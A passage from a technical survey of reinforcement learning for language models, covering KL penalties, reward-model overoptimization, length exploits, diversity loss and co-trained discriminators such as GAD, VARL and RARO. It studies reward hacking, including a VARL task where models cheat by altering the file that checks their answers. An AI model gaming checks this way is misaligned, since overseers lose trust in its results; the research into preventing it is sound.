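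$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p^*) + \beta\log Z$. $Z$ does not depend on the generator, and the KL divergence is zero only when $p_{\text{gen}} = p^*$. The best generator is therefore the reference model with each text's probability reweighted by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$.

Suppose one output has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference model and a reward 5 higher than all the others.

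| $\beta$ | Weight $e^{5/\beta}$ | Probability of the output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 485 million | 99.998% |

The output changes abruptly from rare to dominant, with its probability passing 50% at $\beta \approx 0.54$. If its high reward is a mistake, a penalty only slightly too weak can let that output dominate. An output with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

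The formula also connects the KL penalty to earlier GANs. If the reference model gives every text the same probability, the penalty becomes an entropy bonus. With $\log D$ as the reward, the best generator is then proportional to $D^{1/\beta}$, as Che and colleagues showed in 2017. If the reward is instead the log-odds $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ and $\beta = 1$, the best generator is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\,D/(1-D)$, which has the same form as MaliGAN's target distribution. When $D$ is the ideal discriminator between real text and the reference model's samples, this distribution equals $p_{\text{data}}$. With a KL penalty, a generator trained against a frozen discriminator can therefore learn to match real text, where it would otherwise collapse completely.

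### Missing text and improbable text

Likelihood mixing adds the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_{\text{gen}}(x)]$ to the objective. This is a forward KL penalty, which penalizes the generator for assigning low probability to real text. RLHF instead uses a reverse KL penalty, which penalizes producing text that is improbable under the reference model.

Two small examples show the difference, with both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set to 0.1. In the first, real text and the reference model contain equal amounts of A and B, but A's reward is 1 higher than B's. In the second, the reward for nonsense is 1 higher than for everything else. Real text contains no nonsense, and the reference model produces it once in a million outputs.

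| Result for the best generator | Likelihood mixing | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of B that remains | 4.8% | 0.005% |
| Share of nonsense | 90% | 2.2% |

Likelihood mixing keeps about a thousand times more of B than the KL penalty, under which B almost disappears. But the KL penalty keeps nonsense rare, while likelihood mixing allows the generator to write nonsense 90% of the time, because real sentences would still have a tenth of their original probability.

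In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, with a reward model, a KL penalty and likelihood updates on GPT-3's pretraining data. Without the likelihood updates, RLHF reduced performance on several public language benchmarks. Adding them largely reversed these losses and reduced the reward only slightly. A stronger KL penalty reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on two of the benchmarks, SQuAD and DROP.

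The pretraining data consisted of general text rather than alternative answers to the same prompts, so it could help the model keep its broader abilities but did not directly train it to vary its answers to a given instruction.

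## Reward-model overoptimization in language model training

RLHF uses a KL penalty because a reward model only estimates human judgement. Training against the reward model usually improves both the score and the answers at first. Later, the score often keeps rising while the answers get worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains this for fixed reward models.

### The RLHF pipeline

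Training starts with a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number $R$, learns to predict their choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

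$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{R(y_1)}}{e^{R(y_1)} + e^{R(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y_1) - R(y_2))}}$$

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead to 88%. The reward model's loss is the average of $-\log P$ over the choices people made. This loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change it. RankGAN's one-to-one reward has the same form, but it compares a generated sentence with a human one, while RLHF typically compares two generated answers.

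In the last stage, the language model becomes the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient makes high-scoring answers more probable, subject to the KL penalty. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how much each update can change the policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log(p_{\text{gen}}/p_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and fits it to the comparisons with the same formula, so the policy learns directly from people's choices.

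### The gold-model experiment

Tracking true quality during training would take a huge number of human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of these labels and served as proxies. A GPT-3 policy, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, then optimised a proxy's score, while the gold model's scores served as the measure of true quality.

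Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In reinforcement learning, PPO trained the policy, mostly without a KL penalty. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy stayed the same but wrote $n$ answers to each prompt, and the proxy picked its favourite. They measured the distance from the initial policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. The gold score, set to zero for the initial policy, followed a different curve for each method:

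$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy, and $\beta$ here is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gold score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.16$, the peak is at a distance of 2.5 and has a gold score of 1.

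| Answers per prompt, $n$ | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.93 |
| 100 million | 17.42 | 4.17 | 0.55 |

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines more gradually than the best-of-$n$ curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed its prediction with up to 60,000.

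These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are far more erratic. When the prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

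Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation against them did less damage. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started from a better level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

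### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise, so picking answers with high proxy scores partly means picking answers whose noise happens to be high. If the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra proxy point brings only half a gold point on average. The noise slows improvement in the gold score but can't reverse it.

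Something else must cause the gold score to fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They expect this kind of failure to account for most of the $\beta$ term.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy but did not change the gold score. The penalty worked like stopping the training early, because it limited how far the policy could follow the proxy's mistakes without helping it avoid them. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

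Collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model during the process should help more. If the total distance $d$ is divided equally among $k$ reward models, and the constants stay the same for each, the predicted gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Under the formula, the new peak is $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. This growth can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when each step becomes too short.

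The gold model is also only a model, so the experiment leaves out a second source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they want.

### Later scaling studies

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-type methods when GPT-4-judged win rates replace the gold score. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results are better evidence for a rise and fall than for the exact formula.

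Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as a choice among answers whose true rewards are independent normal variables. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

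where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Extra comparisons don't help if $K$ is too small, and a larger $K$ doesn't help without more comparisons. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well (0.990), but one in $\sqrt{M}$ fitted clearly worse (0.803). Under the fitted law, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons improves the peak score only about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. They used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted existing answers but did not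 train a policy, so they did not test reinforcement learning.

### The best judge may not train the best policy

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds in creative writing. "Answer-Only" judges name the better of two stories immediately and are trained by supervised fine-tuning. "Thinking" judges write their reasoning first and are trained by GRPO, with a reward for a correct verdict. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on votes for Reddit stories, provided the labels for both. It agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time.

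On a fixed set of human-written stories, the Thinking judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then used each judge to train a policy by online DPO, which repeatedly generates new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices. The gold judge compared the resulting stories, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a larger lead means a higher chance of winning.

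Policies trained by Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak rating than those trained by Thinking judges in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to about a 67% chance of winning on the usual Elo scale. Policies trained by Thinking judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

Even among versions of the same judge, higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy. A 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Razin and colleagues attribute slow learning from accurate reward models to scores that vary too little. That explanation does not apply directly here, because DPO uses only the judge's choice between two stories. The judges may instead differ in how well they evaluate stories unlike the human-written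 ones they were trained on. Raychev and colleagues consider this plausible but did not establish it.

The gold judge may have favoured the Answer-Only side, since it is itself an Answer-Only model from the same family as the others. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger model to compare the best stories from two of the settings, it chose the Answer-Only policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, too small a margin to show a clear preference. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. Judge size had a clearer effect. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge gave the best results.

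### Longer answers and other exploits

The best-documented exploit is writing longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-generated preferences in conversations (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they compared rewards for answers of similar length before and after PPO.

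| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The win rates measure how often a panel of language models preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before PPO. A reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length worked about as well as the learned reward model. The judges may prefer longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples produced longer answers than training for length and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged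 repetitive padding, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive.

The reward models caused much of the problem. The WebGPT reward model correctly predicted 61.5% of held-out human choices. When Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned little besides length, although balancing may also have left it with less data. A stronger KL penalty and other changes to PPO often shortened the answers, but always with some loss of reward. In DPO-type methods, a length correction did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

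Other exploits involve particular words and phrases. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme case in which a request for an example of a generous company produced an endless loop of phrases such as "ensure trust and credibility". The proxy model scored this answer 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

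How a reward model computes its score affects how much it relies on exact wording. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary reward models with the implicit kind used in DPO, trained from the same language models on the same preferences. The implicit models were usually less accurate when the answers were paraphrased or translated, because they relied more on individual tokens. When the subject changed to mathematics or programming, the implicit models did as well as the ordinary ones or better.

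### Loss of diversity

RLHF can also make a model's answers more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF produced less varied output than supervised fine-tuning. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) calls a related problem "default collapse".

Raychev and colleagues found that, in one setting, 94% of the best Answer-Only policy's stories began with the same line, even though the prompts were different. The gold judge still rated that policy highly because it compared stories two at a time rather than evaluating the whole collection.

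Some of this loss of variety comes from the objective, because a weak KL penalty lets the highest-scoring kind of answer dominate even when the reward model is accurate. But *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports more varied answers than ordinary RLHF produces, as measured by Self-BLEU and sentence embeddings, along with higher quality scores from GPT-4.

### The parallels with language GANs

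Authors have explicitly drawn only some of the parallels between these failures and those of language GANs. The others are inferences from separate experiments.

| Failure | Language GANs | RLHF | Status of the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting cheap cues | Generators match sentence length or edit size without writing better text | Policies write longer answers or repeat favoured phrases | Drawn by Gao and colleagues for fixed discriminators |
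| Collapse towards high-scoring forms | Repeated captions and generic replies | Shared opening lines and looping phrases | Inference |
| Uninformative rewards | Nearly all samples score close to zero | A reward model gives a prompt's answers nearly equal scores | Inference for RLHF, but drawn by authors for newer co-trained discriminators |

Gao and colleagues introduce overoptimization as a problem of "static learned models, such as discriminators and reward models". This description fits a frozen discriminator better than a GAN's, which keeps learning. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) also connect discriminators to overoptimization in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. When they trained a language model on the score of a simple discriminator and kept the discriminator frozen, the model exploited length.

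Length cues can push models toward either shorter or longer text. SeqGAN tended to write short sentences, while RLHF favours long answers because reward models often score them higher.

The two kinds of collapse are most alike in dialogue, where a generator can rely on "I don't know" much as the story-writing policy relied on one opening line. But a GAN discriminator can learn to penalise an overused reply, while a frozen reward model will keep scoring it just as highly.

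Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows learning. The same limit on the policy gradient applies to a discriminator's score, which gives the third parallel a mathematical basis. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) makes the link to GANs explicit, citing their history as a warning that a discriminator which learns too quickly gives the policy an uninformative signal. Its system therefore updates the discriminator only when the policy's adversarial reward is high enough. That discriminator trains alongside the policy, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

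### Where the analogy fails

A reward model scores how good an answer is, while a discriminator estimates whether it came from a person or the generator. The survey of reward models by Yu and colleagues accordingly treats learning from demonstrations, which includes the GAN-style methods, separately from learning from preferences. Once a generator matches human text, an ideal discriminator provides no signal for further improvement, but an ideal reward model would still score some answers above others, so the policy could improve beyond its examples. A discriminator would give low scores to answers that were better than human ones if people rarely wrote such answers.

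Most RLHF reward models are frozen before the policy trains. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts them with its own discriminator, which keeps learning from the policy's answers. Even an ideal discriminator's scores go out of date as soon as the generator changes, whereas an ideal reward model remains correct for any policy as long as people's preferences stay the same. A frozen reward model causes trouble because it is a flawed estimate of those preferences, and the policy moves towards answers where the flaws matter more.

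Their losses suggest that discriminators and reward models also tend to make different errors. A discriminator's loss does not depend on how it ranks generated sentences, so it can score all of them close to zero without learning which is better. A reward model trained on pairs of generated answers cannot do this. If it gives the preferred answer 1 and the other −1, its loss is 0.13, and swapping the scores raises the loss to 2.13. It therefore has to learn to distinguish between the policy's own answers, at least in pairs like those people have compared. Far from that data, its scores can still differ clearly but favor the worse answer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy's score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so the policy still had a strong signal, but following it led to worse answers.

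## Training the discriminator alongside a large language model

Unlike a frozen reward model, a co-trained discriminator can adapt to the policy's latest answers, and it needs only examples of good text instead of human comparisons. SeqGAN and its successors already worked this way, but their networks were small and captured little about language beyond one dataset. If that gap caused their failures, large pretrained models should avoid them.

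TextGAIL (2020) was an early attempt to use a pretrained generator and discriminator. Its contrastive discriminator compared real text with generated text instead of judging each alone. PPO was used to update the generator. Reinforcement learning with generative adversarial feedback (RLGAF) followed in 2023, and several experiments with larger models began in late 2025.

### Imitating GPT-5-Chat

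Developers often train a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher is available only as an online service, they can see its answers but not its probabilities, so they usually fine-tune the student on those answers by maximum likelihood. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, from Microsoft Research, instead trains the student on its own answers and rewards it for resembling the teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The method is called generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

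The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that gives each answer a score $S$. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers, and the discriminator compares each one with the teacher's answer. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss used for RLHF reward models, except that the teacher's answer always counts as preferred. GRPO then trains the student with $S$ as the reward.

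Because the score $S$ is unbounded, the reward can stay informative when the discriminator is dominant. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 5 and two student answers score −1 and −2. The student answers have a 0.25% and 0.09% chance of beating the teacher's. These probabilities would be almost equal as rewards, but the scores differ by a full point. However, like an ordinary discriminator's loss, this loss does not train the discriminator to rank the student's answers against each other.

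The Bradley–Terry loss worked better than the usual classification loss, with a 3-billion-parameter student scoring 48.9 rather than 47.9. SeqGAN used the classification loss, and Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) used it to learn reasoning rewards from expert demonstrations.

These scores come from GPT-4o, which wrote its own answers to 500 held-out chatbot prompts and rated each student's answers against them. The teacher scored 51.7 and averaged 329 tokens per answer.

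| Student | Score before training | Score, fine-tuning | Score, GAD | Tokens, fine-tuning | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat fine-tuning for every student, and did so again on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning helped little or made the Qwen students slightly worse. In almost every pairing tested, human judges preferred GAD's answers in more than half of the comparisons and the alternative in fewer than 30%.

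But the GAD students wrote answers 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's on these prompts, while the fine-tuned students stayed within 4% of the teacher's length. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so part of GAD's advantage may come from length. The GAD students had not matched the teacher's length even though it is one of the easiest cues for a discriminator to learn.

GAD also tends to concentrate the student on part of the teacher's distribution. In a toy experiment, the teacher's distribution over ten categories had several peaks, while the student could represent only one. Likelihood training spread the student across all the categories, whereas GAD concentrated it on one peak. The paper treats this as an advantage for a student that can't copy everything its teacher does. If the tendency goes too far, it becomes mode collapse, which GPT-4o's ratings would probably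 not reveal because it rated one answer at a time.

### Two ways to start badly

Before adversarial training, GAD has a warm-up epoch. The student learns from the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood, while the discriminator learns to distinguish the two models' answers. Removing each half of the warm-up from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student gave these results:

| Training | Chatbot prompts | Other prompts |
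|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without generator warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without its own warm-up, the student wrote answers that were easy to tell from the teacher's, and the paper attributes the weaker result to this gap. The student still improved because it was already a capable chatbot, so this was a mild version of SeqGAN's failure after too little pretraining.

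Leaving out the discriminator's warm-up did more damage, so an undertrained discriminator was a bigger problem here than a dominant one. The student had already learned from the teacher's answers, but the discriminator had not learned to judge them, and its feedback barely improved the student further.

A larger discriminator did not help either. Pairing the 3B student with a 7B discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Pairing the 7B student with a 14B discriminator lowered its score from 50.8 to 50.5, a difference small enough to be chance.

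### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

GAD's most direct test of co-training compares it with a frozen discriminator. In the frozen version, the student first trained on the teacher's answers for one epoch. The student was then held fixed while the discriminator trained on its answers for two epochs, after which the discriminator served as a fixed reward model. After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit this reward model, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536. The co-trained version showed no such behaviour over the full run, which the paper describes as thousands of steps.

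The result is plausible because Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal's frozen discriminator failed in the same way. The evidence that GAD is stable is less complete, because the published students come from checkpoints selected for the highest GPT-4o score and an acceptable answer length. Their moderate lengths are partly due to this selection and do not show that training alone would control length.

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference in mathematics. Its reasoner receives one reward for a correct final answer and another from a discriminator, which judges whether each piece of roughly 320 tokens of reasoning is sound. The second reward is the share of pieces judged sound, so two attempts with wrong final answers can still receive different rewards.

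A 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator evaluated a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The scores are the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With an unadapted, frozen critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
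| With a fine-tuned, frozen discriminator | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| With a co-trained discriminator | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The unadapted critic added almost nothing to the reward for correct answers. Fine-tuning it on judgements by another model, GPT-o4-mini, made it useful even when frozen, and co-training added another 2 to 3 points. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so this last gain is less than one extra problem, but Liu and colleagues averaged their main results over three training runs with ten evaluations each.

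Not all of the gain comes from adversarial training. The co-trained discriminator receives one reward for distinguishing the reasoner's steps from reference solutions and another for judgments that match whether the final answer was correct. The reasoner scored 59.4 on AIME 2024 with only the second reward, which involves no imitation, and 60.2 with only the first. The reasoner is also trained to produce correct final answers, which it can't do just by fooling the discriminator. This may be why the frozen version remained useful.

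### Multiplying correctness by resemblance

Damani and colleagues, at MIT, made correctness a condition for any reward at all. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), uses

$$R(x) = c(x)\,D(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 if an automatic check accepts the answer and 0 if not, and $D(x)$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it. An incorrect answer earns nothing, however human it looks. The expected reward is therefore the share of answers that pass, multiplied by the average $D$ among those that do. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, so it can't lower its loss by learning to recognise obvious mistakes.

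With an ideal discriminator, this average has an exact form. Let $p_{\text{gen}}$ be the distribution of the model's correct answers. Then

$$\sum_x p_{\text{gen}}(x)\, D^*(x) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_x \frac{(p_{\text{data}}(x) - p_{\text{gen}}(x))^2}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions match and 2 when they do not overlap, so the average reward for a correct answer lies between 0 and 1/2.

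Suppose 90% of human bug fixes are small edits and 10% are complete rewrites, while the model's correct fixes are 20% small edits and 80% rewrites. An ideal discriminator would score a small edit 0.82 and a rewrite 0.11, so the model's fixes would average 0.25. If the model matched the human proportions, the average from an updated discriminator would be 0.5. If it wrote only small edits, it would score 0.82 with the old discriminator but 0.47 with an updated one, so collapse scores higher than matching the human proportions only until the discriminator is updated.

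The Vincze–Le Cam formula is consistent with the earlier result that raw $D$ reduces the KL divergence from real text to the even mixture. The formula gives the reward after the discriminator has fully adapted, while the earlier result describes the direction of a single update with the discriminator fixed. Both divergences reach zero only when the generator's distribution exactly matches that of real text.

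Damani and colleagues chose $D$ over three alternatives because it is the only one that is both positive and bounded.

| Reward for a correct answer | Related divergence | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | Reverse KL | Any number |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | One half of Jensen–Shannon | Above 0, no upper limit |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | Squared Hellinger | Above 0, no upper limit |
| $D$ | Vincze–Le Cam | Between 0 and 1 |

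A negative reward would punish correct answers. If correct answers averaged log-odds of −2 and wrong answers received 0, the expected reward would be −1 for a model with a 50% pass rate and −1.6 for one with an 80% pass rate. A model that was always wrong would score highest, at 0. If the reward for correct answers is instead $D$, with an average of 0.2, the expected reward rises from 0.10 at a 50% pass rate to 0.16 at 80%. Limiting individual rewards also prevents one unusual answer from dominating an update.

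This choice brings back SeqGAN's weakness, since a dominant discriminator can push every $D$ towards zero. VARL also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small differences in $D$ stay small. It therefore relies on preventing this dominance by updating the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80%.

### Results with VARL

In bug fixing, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from 22,000 human corrections of faulty Python programs. VARL, which combines the discriminator's reward with a reward for correctness, raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on correctness alone. The model trained on correctness alone mostly rewrote the programs from scratch, despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as human ones. Training on the discriminator's reward alone had produced small edits but not correct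 ones.

Stories have no automatic check for correctness, so during training an AI judge decided whether the model's story was better than a human one. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, according to a different judge, GPT-5.5. Training on the first judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate but the least varied stories, while VARL's stories were closer to the human distribution. Damani and colleagues measured this by labelling 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre and pacing, and comparing the labels with those of human stories. This comparison is better evidence against mode collapse than a win rate, although a language model assigned the labels and they don't measure repeated wording.

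The third task, the arithmetic puzzles from the section on surface features, tests whether a discriminator can make up for a flawed check. A model can pass by altering the file that checks its answers. VARL reduced this cheating to about 1%. Models trained on the demonstrations by likelihood and then on the flawed check cheated more than 96% of the time, whether the KL coefficient was 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

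Damani and colleagues attribute the KL penalty's failure to its focus on individual tokens. A cheating answer can reuse most of the reference model's usual tokens, which adds little penalty, whereas a discriminator evaluates the whole answer. The coefficients were also small. With a reward of 1 for passing and $\beta = 0.01$, the formula for the best generator multiplies the relative probability of a passing answer by $e^{100}$. The comparison therefore shows that weak penalties fail to prevent cheating, but a stronger one might have reduced it while lowering accuracy somewhat.

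About 10% of the demonstrations also cheated, so distribution matching would predict more cheating than the 1% figure. If the model cheated only 1% of the time, an ideal discriminator would score cheating at about 0.91, which would train the model to cheat more. VARL's discriminator also trains on a sample of old answers, including some from an early rise in cheating, which may have kept its score for cheating low. The benefit depends on most demonstrations being honest, and Damani and colleagues do not claim that VARL will always prevent this kind of exploitation.

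Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them mattered in this task. If a cheating answer has $D = 0.05$ and an honest but wrong one has $D = 0.6$, adding the rewards gives $1 + 0.05 = 1.05$ for the cheating answer and $0 + 0.6 = 0.6$ for the honest one, so a model that can't solve the puzzle gains a lot by cheating. Multiplying them gives 0.05 and 0, which leaves only a slight incentive to cheat. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

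### Length again

The discriminator described earlier, which relied on length and so made story lengths swing up and down, was built from an 8-billion-parameter language model, so pretraining did not prevent this shortcut. The model trained with this discriminator also received lower scores from the judge. When GAD's discriminator was frozen, the student's answers grew longer and longer. Co-training stops such one-way growth because the discriminator learns to penalise whichever length has become too common, but it can cause lengths to cycle instead.

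Damani and colleagues avoided most of this by having the discriminator compare descriptions of the stories instead of the stories themselves. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, described each story's plot, style and tone. Training became more stable and the judge's reward rose. But the discriminator can't correct any fault that the descriptions omit, such as a repeated sentence, so someone has to decide in advance which properties the descriptions should cover.

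They acknowledge that their other measures also reduced instability but did not remove it. On stories, the Llama model did not train stably without a small KL penalty, even with the discriminator in place.

### A critic that reasons and can declare a tie

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, replaced the numerical score with a written judgement. (They are not the Cai and colleagues who measured detection accuracy.) In their system, RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic receives that answer and an expert's, unlabelled, reasons about them, and then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

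In the mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it did best to choose an answer only when it was more than 55% sure. The policy received 1 if the critic mistook its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The tie option gives training a stable end point. Once the policy is as good as the expert, the critic does best to declare a tie, and the policy receives a steady 0.6. Without that option, the critic would have to guess, and the policy's reward would jump randomly between 0 and 1.

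The table shows the main results. Countdown is a puzzle in which four numbers must make 24, and DeepMath is a large set of mathematics problems. GPT-5 judged the poems against human-written ones.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry wins, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
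| Reward for correct answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO nearly matched training with an answer checker on Countdown but not on DeepMath. The DeepMath result also needs careful interpretation because the expert's answer is the correct solution. The critic can declare a tie when the two answers agree, without solving the problem, so it works partly as an answer checker. The critic has no correct answer to compare against in poetry. RARO's gain there was large, but it still won only a quarter of the comparisons.

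Removing one component at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter version on DeepMath showed which ones mattered:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
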